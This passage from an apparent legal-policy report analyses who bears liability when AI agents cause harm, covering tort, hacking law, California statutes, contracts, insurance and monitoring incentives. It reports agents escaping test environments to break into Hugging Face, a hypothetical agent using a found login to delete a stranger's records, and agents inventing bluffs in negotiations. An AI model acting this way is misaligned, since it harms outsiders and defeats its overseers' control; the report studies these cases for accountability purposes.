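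The deletion in Event B was arguably a case of the "excessive loyalty" that Lior warns about. Riedl and Desai describe loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit above all else, and would train AI agents to be loyal except where loyalty breaks the law. Only that exception protects the supplier in this case. A developer that trained its model harder for loyalty than for obeying the law would make such deletions more likely.

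A duty of loyalty could also make the supplier's case harder to prove. Warner's draft gives the AI agent's records to Ada, restricts sharing her data with anyone else, and lets her have the records deleted. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence and can punish people who expect a lawsuit and destroy it anyway. But Ada may not know that her AI agent has harmed anybody. If she has its records erased every month to protect her privacy, the log of the AI agent's deletion could be gone before the supplier works out whose AI agent was responsible.

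According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents when presenting the bill. Like the supplier, Hugging Face was an outsider rather than a user. For businesses harmed through fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", the draft provides for a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals, but sets no deadline.

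## Who answers for harm that nobody intended or asked for?

In Event B, Ada asked for paper and her AI agent deleted a stranger's records. Neither she nor the provider nor the developer wanted that. This lack of intent is a problem whichever body of law applies, because many wrongs depend on what a person meant or knew. Fraud requires someone who knew that a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true. Hacking requires someone who meant to get into the computer. Negligence requires no intent, but the harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

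This gap in responsibility is rare with human workers, because a clerk who uses another company's login knows what they are doing. An AI agent can take the same steps without any person knowing. The problem will grow if, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect, AI agents become more able to do things that would be illegal for a human.

### Hacking without a hacker

The CFAA, the hacking law behind Amazon's suit against Perplexity, applies only to people who gain access *intentionally*. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents found an unknown software flaw during a test, used it to escape their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found similar break-ins. Some of its instructions told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had made this untrue.

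Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that lawyers generally think neither company is likely to have violated the CFAA, because no human decided to break in. The agent itself cannot be the violator either, since the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* held that an AI agent is a tool and cannot be the one who gains access.

A jury convicted Robert Morris under the CFAA for damage he had not meant to do, and some people raise his case as an objection. In 1988 he released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and knocked out parts of the early internet. The appeals court held that only the access had to be intentional, and Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a program to enter Hugging Face, and Ada's case is even less like Morris's, since all she did was order paper.

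Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this warning from a Bloomberg report. The warning is convincing for crimes that require intent, but less so for tort, because the supplier in Event B can still sue for negligence.

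The warning matters for policy because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", a position that is reasonable only if they are in fact liable.

### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose two rules that avoid the need to find a state of mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the law would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Stricter standards that already apply to humans, such as a fiduciary's duty, would still apply, so nobody could lower their obligations by replacing a person with software.

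Suppose Ada's AI agent tells the paper seller that a rival has offered the same order for $1,600, when no rival has. Ada doesn't know about the false claim, so under the ordinary rules she has not committed fraud. Under Ayres and Balkin's rules, the seller could recover if Ada or the provider had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the agent from inventing offers.

They justify the change by arguing that the law often considers states of mind in order to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, because a harsher rule would deter people from lawful speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter it from speaking.

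This is a good argument about programs, but people would pay the damages, and people can be frightened. Ada might stop letting her AI agent negotiate. That may be acceptable when the penalty is money, but not when it is prison. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as an area where intent matters, but they work out their approach only for defamation and copyright. For defamation, they compare a model that falsely accuses people of crimes to a badly designed product, and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. For copyright, they would let a company claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as installing filters. Neither example involves an AI agent accessing someone else's computer.

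They also impose duties on designers, hosts and users, but give no rule for dividing the loss among them. A bill they cite, proposed by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner in December 2023, was more definite. It would impose strict liability for certain violations of securities law involving AI, without proof of intent, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The defendant would thus have to show what precautions it took, which is easier than having a victim find out.

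### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the concept of intent but define it by its role in law. Courts cannot observe anyone's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct. If a man tries three locked doors and then climbs through a window, a court would infer that he meant to get in, even if he later denies it. Courts also find intent in companies, which have no minds, by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Some courts also combine what different employees knew. If one engineer at Ada's provider knew that the AI agent used logins it found, and another knew that it never asked before deleting, such a court could treat the provider as knowing both.

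Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct in a similar way. The AI agent would not become a legal person or take any blame. Its behaviour would be grounds for treating an act as intentional, and the responsibility would fall on the people and companies behind it. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target", they write. They propose five factors for deciding when to do this, and Event B gives mixed results:

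| Factor | Reason it counts | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between the instruction and the act makes the act more than an extension of the instruction | Strong: Ada asked for paper |
| Goal persistence | Adapting to obstacles suggests purpose | Strong: the AI agent found a way around an error |
| Inducement of reliance | Designers who invite trust should expect people to act on it | Weak: the supplier never relied on the AI agent |
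| Opacity | Victims cannot prove a specific human intent when nobody can reconstruct the system's behaviour | Depends on the provider's logs |
| Deployment context | Risky settings and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | Weak: an ordinary business purchase |

One experiment tested persistence by having an AI agent build a small server program 50 times despite obstacles such as missing components, refused permissions and corrupted settings. The agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal with an easier one. In a second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, much like the false rival offer in Ada's case. The settings were artificial, and Claude Code, another AI system, designed and ran most of this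 work with little human steering. Still, a company that puts such an agent on the market can hardly claim to be surprised when it works around an error message or bluffs a seller.

The theory is weakest in its comparison with companies. A company's intent comes from human employees who actually wanted or knew something. In Event B, nobody at the provider wanted the deletion or knew about it, so a court has no human state of mind to attribute to the provider. Attributing the AI agent's apparent purpose to the provider may be sensible, but it goes further than corporate law does.

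Opacity is also an odd factor, because the lack of an explanation for what a system did is no evidence that it acted on purpose. Opacity is a better reason to make the company explain itself. Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled the system and cannot reconstruct what it did.

The factors also don't settle which human should answer. Gervais and Nay observe that developers shape the system's behaviour, deployers choose the safeguards and users decide how far to rely on it, and would distribute responsibility accordingly. A careless reading could lead a court to treat Ada as having deliberately destroyed the supplier's records, which could expose her to punitive damages even though she first learned of the crime from the invoice. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, Lee, Ryan and colleagues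 (2026) point out that no court has adopted the five factors as a test. They recommend that litigators use the factors to organise evidence, which is probably the best use for them for now.

Gervais and Nay are more cautious about crime, which they call the "least tractable" area. They would look for *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, instead of attributing a guilty mind to a machine. The prosecutor would examine a human's decision to release the AI agent and could leave aside the moment of the break-in. A company could not protect itself by refusing to test its system, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. This seems the most promising way to close the gap in hacking law, but a legislature would have to adopt it, since recklessness does not satisfy a statute that requires intent.

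### Can ordinary tort law cope?

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that scholars have exaggerated the problem and blames "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology must need new law. Courts have developed ways to decide cases where the cause is uncertain, such as when a patient dies after a doctor's mistake and nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved them. They could do the same when nobody can tell whether better training would have stopped an AI agent from causing harm.

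This is persuasive for most of Event B. The supplier can argue, without a theory of machine intent, that the provider should have required approval before deletions. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course, and the PocketOS deletion was a warning of that kind of harm.

One refinement Herbosch proposes is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The supplier might then argue that the developer had trained the model on too few examples of when to leave a login alone. But if every training gap counted, almost any mistake by a model would be a manufacturing defect, and the developer would in effect be strictly liable. Herbosch also notes that AI can benefit people who never pay for it. If its makers are liable for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit,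 they could supply too little AI.

The analysis covers only "weak" AI, which performs specific, targeted tasks, and gives a spam filter as one example. A spam filter makes the same sort of mistake repeatedly, so its maker can learn what to guard against. An AI agent that can use any program on a computer can go wrong in far more ways, including some that nobody has seen. Negligence law works well once an accident of the same kind has happened before, but it often leaves the first victims to bear their own losses.

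### California's ban on blaming the AI

*Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which California's governor signed on 13 October 2025, bars defendants from blaming an AI system for acting autonomously. In Event B, it would bind the developer, the provider and Ada.

The California legislature acted although the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), had found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The analysis cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would read the bill as barring all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The senate amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

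Quite a lot remained open. Under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, where the rule now stands, a defendant may still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. In Event B, this would work out roughly as follows:

- **Barred:** "The AI agent did this by itself, so we did not cause it."
- **Allowed:** "No reasonable company would have expected it to search old files for logins."
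- **Allowed:** "Ada left a working login where it could find one."
- **Allowed:** "The records were already corrupt, so the deletion made no difference."

The first two arguments are similar, and a good lawyer will recast one as the other, but they differ in law. The barred argument treats the AI agent as an outsider whose independent act breaks the causal chain between the defendant and the harm, and it would succeed even if the provider had been fully aware of the danger. The foreseeability argument fails once the supplier shows that the provider knew or should have known of the danger.

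The statute does not relieve plaintiffs of proving intent where a claim requires it, as a hacking claim does. A defendant can still say "I never meant to enter that computer", because that is a denial of intent, not a defence of autonomy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said explicitly that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded with regret that it would not make cases any easier to prove. Lee and colleagues call the statute narrow and note that it does not create strict liability.

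### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. Everything in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is an allegation the state has yet to prove.

According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state does not allege that anyone at OpenAI told them to do it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. The main alleged lapses are these:

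- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing that it builds into its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It did not follow its own internal policies, although it had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant watch.

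California also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Earlier incidents involved the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In another incident, AI agents allegedly gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI.

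Bonta's claims avoid the intent gap. The first is *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a factory's smoke or a blocked road. Here, the public shares an interest in the safety of computers connected to the internet. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted to hack anyone, though what the company knew may matter a great deal. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A court could also examine what OpenAI knew, which explains why the complaint features the 80 incidents and the missed signs so prominently. It is open to argument whether running a badly contained experiment is similar enough to selling lead paint for the same reasoning to apply.

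The second claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It concerns what OpenAI told people about its testing. Because humans wrote those statements, the state can win if the statements were likely to mislead, without any theory of how an AI agent's acts count as a company's.

The state wants an injunction, an order to remove the danger, repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

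OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Anthropic's break-ins lend this some support. It may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities, but it could backfire as a legal argument. Although courts consider industry custom, a whole industry can be careless, and if every laboratory faces the problem, each should have foreseen it.

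The case is simpler than Event B in one important respect, because the AI agents were under test inside OpenAI and served no outside user. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so there is no one in Ada's position, and no separate provider, to share the blame. If the state won, the supplier would learn something about how closely a developer must watch its own experiments, but little about who answers for an AI agent that a customer has put to work.

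### The Federal Trade Commission

Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, reported FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's warning on 28 September that accountability for "rogue" AI lies with human operators, not their tools. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, takes this to mean that a company's liability under consumer protection law covers what its AI agents do on their own, even if criminal hacking laws do not.

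The FTC can take this position because the ban on unfair practices does not depend on intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. On 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended the same law and state tort law to a Senate subcommittee as bases for civil cases over AI agents. He also asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

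Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed more protective of developers. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing a company because other people might misuse its general-purpose tool stretched the FTC's powers and threatened innovation. The two positions are compatible because a person who posts a fake review has chosen to do so and can be held responsible. When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter, there is no such person to hold responsible instead of the company.

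This would help the supplier in Event B only indirectly. The FTC could order the provider to add an approval step, particularly if it found a hundred similar deletions a year. Getting money for the victims would be harder, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds. The remaining ways work best against companies that have broken a specific rule.

### Three proposed rules

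Several proposals would go further than existing law. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced by 1 October 2026. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), it would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law. The bill has the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

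Accounts of the bill's standard differ. Roll Call reported that when Hawley announced the bill, the plan was to hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes a duty on developers to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference could decide a case, because a developer that never thought about stray logins may have been unreasonable but was not reckless, since it did not consciously ignore a risk. The criminal part is also narrower in Hawley's announcement, which referred to companies and users who deploy an AI agent *to commit crimes*. Those people already intend the crime, so a provision limited to them would not cover harm that nobody intended.

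Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in the same month. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

In July, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, for which the law has long imposed strict liability because they stay dangerous however careful people are. The bill would apply only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Only developers of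 very large general-purpose models, trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, would be liable. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them.

| | Hawley and Murphy | Trahan | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking by an AI agent | Harm from a developer's AI agent | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model |
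| Defendant | Developers, and those who deploy AI agents | Developers | Frontier developers only; deployers and users are exempt |
| Is care a defence? | Yes, though accounts of the standard differ | No | No |
| Status | Introduced in the Senate | Draft, October 2026 | Model text that a legislature would have to adopt |

The model bill also rules out any argument that the AI acted on its own or unexpectedly. The word "unexpectedly" takes it further than California's statute, which left open the argument that the harm was not foreseeable. The one exception is for a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model. That developer would answer for what others do with the model only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and only for five years.

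None of this would help the supplier in Event B, whose $60,000 loss is far below the threshold. Reaching $1 billion would take nearly 17,000 such deletions in a year, and even then a court might not count deleted records as property. The Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify either, unless a court regarded a platform for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure.

Hawley and Murphy's bill fits the Hugging Face attack much better. If California can prove that OpenAI saw warning signs and carried on, that conduct would be close to the definition of recklessness. In Event B, the bill would protect Ada, who was forgetful at worst. It might apply to a provider that had read about PocketOS and decided that an approval step was too much trouble.

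Trahan's draft is the only one of the three that would clearly help the supplier if everyone had been careful, provided it covers lost data and sales. It would make the developer liable. But in Ada's case the provider decided which actions need approval, so a developer that only sold access to its model could have to pay for an omission it could not correct.

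## Can companies pass the liability on by contract or insurance?

A company that has to pay for an AI agent's mistake can try to recover the money from an insurer, or from its customers through its terms of service. Ada accepted such terms when she subscribed. They probably include a *cap*, which limits how much she can claim from the provider. They may also include an *indemnity*, her promise to cover the provider's losses if somebody else sues it.

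### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for whatever its AI agents do on their behalf. Users must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and provide oversight that suits the task. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the user is responsible for the transaction and must take the error up with the bank or payment company.

Google's terms for businesses are blunter. Under the *Gemini Enterprise* terms of 18 December 2025, customers are "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising AI agents, "and for all actions they perform". The *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* also leave the customer to decide whether an AI agent is fit for the job.

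Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 8 October 2025, make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". Users therefore accept responsibility even for actions they did not intend.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's liability at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. They took effect on 1 January and cover individuals outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. If Ada pays $30 a month under these terms, she could recover at most $360 of the $16,000 she overspent in Event A. Anthropic's American consumer terms count only six months' payments, which would limit her to $180.

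Ada's $300 loss in Event C would be below the first cap but above the second. But few people would start an arbitration over $300, and OpenAI's terms prohibit class actions. When 25 or more customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, so claims from 100,000 customers would need at least 2,000 batches. Ada could still take her claim to a small-claims court.

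Business contracts look more balanced because the caps protect both sides:

| Terms | Cap | Indemnity from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK (January 2026) | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Businesses and organisations only, for any outsider's claim related to their use |
| Anthropic, American consumers (October 2025) | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Every user, for any claim related to their use |
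| Anthropic, consumers in the UK, EEA and Switzerland (October 2025) | Six months' payments or £100/€100, whichever is greater, with exceptions | None |
| Anthropic, businesses (undated) | 12 months' fees, for both sides | For data the customer supplied and for prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' payments, for both sides, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | For breaches of the agreement, the customer's own applications and its content |

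The two business contracts are less balanced than they look, because their indemnities fall outside the liability cap. A customer that pays $5,000 a year can claim at most $5,000 for an ordinary failure, but could owe the company far more if an outsider sues. Both companies indemnify customers in return, but only for intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model's output infringes a copyright. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, the company would defend a customer against a copyright suit, but not against a suit by a supplier whose records the model had deleted.

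For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* remove the indemnity and cap liability at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is *lower*. A customer on a free trial could therefore recover nothing.

Ada's provider is a customer of the developer. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement requires a company that builds an application on its models to cover third parties' claims related to that application. If the supplier in Event B sued the developer, the developer could claim the cost from the provider, which could try to recover it from Ada. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records that a version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap.

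In September 2026, Perplexity's terms required users to indemnify the company, according to ConductAtlas' *User Must Indemnify Company Entities*. Perplexity had just persuaded the Ninth Circuit that its users were the ones accessing Amazon. If Amazon wins on some other claim, Perplexity could in theory ask those users to pay, though suing its own customers would hurt its business.

### When the terms do not hold

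The supplier never accepted the provider's terms, so the cap does not apply to its claim and it can seek the full $60,000. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz likewise says that contracts between businesses and AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators. The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the AI agent.

Even between Ada and the provider, the indemnity might fail. The supplier probably won by proving that the provider was careless, for example by letting its AI agent delete files without approval. For American customers, OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's commercial terms are governed by California law. California courts generally do not make a customer pay for a company's own active negligence unless the indemnity clearly covers it.

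The provider would have a stronger claim if Ada had broken its rules. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, forbid people from using its AI agents to get into systems without authorisation. The AI agent in Event B broke into the supplier's system, but Ada had only asked it for paper, so it would be hard to argue that she used the product to break in.

In California, a contract also cannot protect a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to caps on damages for wilful injury. In Event C, the provider deliberately steered Ada to a more expensive seller. If she could prove fraud, the cap would probably not protect the provider. She has no such argument in Event A, because nobody at the provider chose to spend $18,000.

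Consumers in Europe have more protection. The UK and EEA/Switzerland versions of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on the same day as the American one, but neither requires users to indemnify the company. Both also preserve the company's liability for fraud and for death or injury caused by its negligence. The difference very likely reflects European and British consumer law, under which an unfair term does not bind a consumer. These protections would not help Ada, since both versions forbid business use. In England, she could argue under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 that a liability cap in the provider's standard terms was unreasonable.

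Companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit their liability under the EU's new product liability directive. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs and the directive covers the loss, a €100 cap in the contract would not apply. American courts likewise disregard disclaimers when a defective new product injures somebody, but they usually let businesses divide purely financial losses by contract. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further for catastrophic harm by voiding contracts that force others to indemnify frontier developers.

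### What insurers cover and exclude

Most businesses carry *general liability* insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. The standard American policy form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so Ada's policy would probably not cover the supplier's records, even if a court in a product liability case did treat data as tangible property. These policies also exclude most liabilities a business takes on by contract, so her insurer would have a second reason to refuse if she owed the money only because of an indemnity.

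Cyber insurance mainly protects a business whose own systems fail or come under attack. It would be more useful to the supplier, whose policy might pay for rebuilding the records and for some of the lost sales.

*Technology errors and omissions* insurance is the type most likely to cover the provider. It covers software companies when a failure in their product or service costs somebody money. Many of these policies do not mention AI, so coverage for an AI agent's break-in depends on general wording about negligent services and unauthorised access.

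Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, often by excluding AI. Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, to be used in professional liability and some other policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

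Insurers are cautious partly because a single fault can produce many claims at once. An insurer can plan for the $6 million of harm that deletions by the provider's AI agent cause in an ordinary year. But a bad update could raise the deletion rate from one order in 20,000 to one in 200. If the provider took a week to notice, that week's roughly 38,000 orders would result in about 190 deletions and cost more than $11 million. If the fault were in the developer's model, other providers covered by the same insurer could have similar losses that week.

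Some insurers already offer cover for AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system before offering cover, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than the insurer expected from the assessment. AIUC, an American start-up, ties its insurance for AI agents to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it helped write, which includes testing whether an agent's safeguards work.

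Insurance that pays only when performance drops suits a customer-service chatbot whose answers get worse, but it may not suit Event B. If the AI agent had always deleted records once in 20,000 orders, its performance had not dropped by the sixtieth deletion, and the insurer could argue that the system performed as expected. A provider should check that its policy covers rare, severe mistakes as well as a decline in average accuracy. It should also check whether the policy still applies after a model change, because an insurer that tested the January version may not want to pay for losses caused by the March version.

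### Who ends up paying the $60,000

Suppose the supplier wins $60,000 from the provider, and a court enforces Ada's indemnity in full. Ada's shop is a company with $15,000 and no other assets, and she has not promised to pay its debts herself. Leaving legal costs aside, the provider pays the supplier $60,000 and has a right to recover all of it from the shop, but can collect only $15,000. The provider loses $45,000, and the shop is probably out of business.

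If Ada had not set up a company, the provider could pursue her savings too. A large retailer could pay an indemnity in full, but most of the provider's 100,000 customers are likely to be closer to Ada's size.

The effect of insurance depends on who bought it. Suppose the provider's policy covers the claim after the provider pays the first $10,000. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the insured's rights against others, a rule called *subrogation*, so the provider's insurer could use the indemnity to collect the shop's $15,000. Ada is protected only if the insurer has agreed not to do this. The shop might instead have its own policy that expressly covers the indemnity after the shop pays the first $5,000.

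| | Ada's shop bears | The provider bears | Insurers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has insurance that covers the claim | $15,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| The provider is insured, and its insurer uses the indemnity | $15,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| The provider is insured, and its insurer has given up claims against customers | $0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the shop is insured, and its policy covers the indemnity | $5,000 | $0 | $55,000 |

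The second row assumes the insurer keeps whatever it collects from the shop, though some states would let the provider recover its own $10,000 first. The first row also applies if both have policies that exclude AI.

The supplier gets its $60,000 in every row only because the provider can pay. If the provider were a start-up with $10,000 and no insurance, the supplier could recover at most $25,000, made up of that $10,000 and the shop's $15,000, and only if no other creditor had a claim to the money. It would lose at least $35,000 despite winning its case.

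## How does each category change developers' oversight and control of their agents?

A start-up with $10,000 and no insurance would lose little more from a $60,000 judgment than from a $10,000 one. Economists study such problems with a simple model of accidents, in which a firm pays for a precaution only if it saves the firm more than it costs. In this model, a rule that holds developers responsible for their AI agents can also give developers a reason to stop watching the agents.

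### The cost of care

Suppose a developer runs its own AI agents for customers, and the agents sometimes harm outsiders, as in Event B. Each year the developer can spend nothing on monitoring, $4 million on automated checks with some human review, or $10 million on a more intensive version. In an average year, the agents cause $30 million of harm with no monitoring, $12 million with the $4 million option, and $9 million with the $10 million option.

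The $4 million version is best for society because it has the lowest combined cost of precautions and harm. Spending another $6 million on monitoring would prevent only $3 million of harm.

The developer makes the same calculation but counts only the share of the harm it expects to pay for, *s*. This share can be below 100% because a court puts part of the blame on someone else, because an indemnity passes the cost to another party, or because victims never discover whose AI agent harmed them.

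| Monitoring | Harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if *s* = 10% | If *s* = 40% | If *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30m | $30m | $3m | $12m | $30m |
| $4m | $12m | $16m | $5.2m | $8.8m | $16m |
| $10m | $9m | $19m | $10.9m | $13.6m | $19m |

The developer prefers the $4 million version to nothing if 30*s* > 4 + 12*s*, which means *s* must be above 22%. So it has to bear a fair amount of the harm, but not all of it, to choose the right precautions.

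These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, if courts treat the $4 million version as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays nothing for the remaining harm. It then monitors if 30*s* > 4, that is, if *s* is above 13%. Negligence can therefore give a less exposed developer a reason to take care, but it leaves victims with $12 million of losses.

As Lior pointed out, negligence also gives a careful developer no reason to limit its *level of activity*, here the number of tasks its AI agents take on. If the remaining $12 million of harm comes from two million tasks, each task causes $6 of harm on average. A task worth only $5 to the developer and its customer should not go ahead, but the developer ignores the $6 of harm because it does not have to pay for it.

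No court would find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, even though the detour endangers more pedestrians. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks this limit on negligence law matters less for AI than for driving. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that courts could treat releasing a dangerous model as negligent in itself, as they can when a company markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

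### Developers that cannot pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the *judgment-proof problem*, in which a firm ignores any liability greater than its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. Even the largest developers could not pay for a big enough disaster.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes:

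| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, at a total cost of $400 million. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic programme is cheapest for it, at $60 million compared with $75 million for the advanced one.

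Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes more care may escape liability altogether. With these figures, that is true only if the required care is not too expensive. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, since paying $50 million is better than losing $60 million. If they required the comprehensive one, the developer would go back to the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. It expects to lose only $100 million without any precautions, so the threat of damages alone cannot justify spending $200 million.

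The Future of Life Institute's model bill has this problem because it would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, the harms most likely to exceed what a developer owns.

Ramakrishnan points out that after a disaster but before the judgment, a developer facing ruin might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

### When watching counts as control

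The developer in the earlier example, which faced $30 million of potential harm, would stop monitoring its AI agents if courts treated monitoring as control and held it responsible for all of the harm when it monitored them, but only 10% when it didn't. It would pay $3 million without monitoring, compared with $16 million if it monitored ($4 million for the monitoring and $12 million for the remaining harm).

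A developer with a 10% share would not have monitored even if monitoring did not count as control, because its total cost would have been $5.2 million with monitoring and $3 million without. But the benefit to its reputation might have made up the $2.2 million difference. When monitoring counts as control, the difference grows to $13 million. The rule also changes the decision of a developer with a 40% share, which would otherwise have monitored but now faces a total cost of $16 million with monitoring and $12 million without. The share above which monitoring saves the developer money rises from 22% to 53%.

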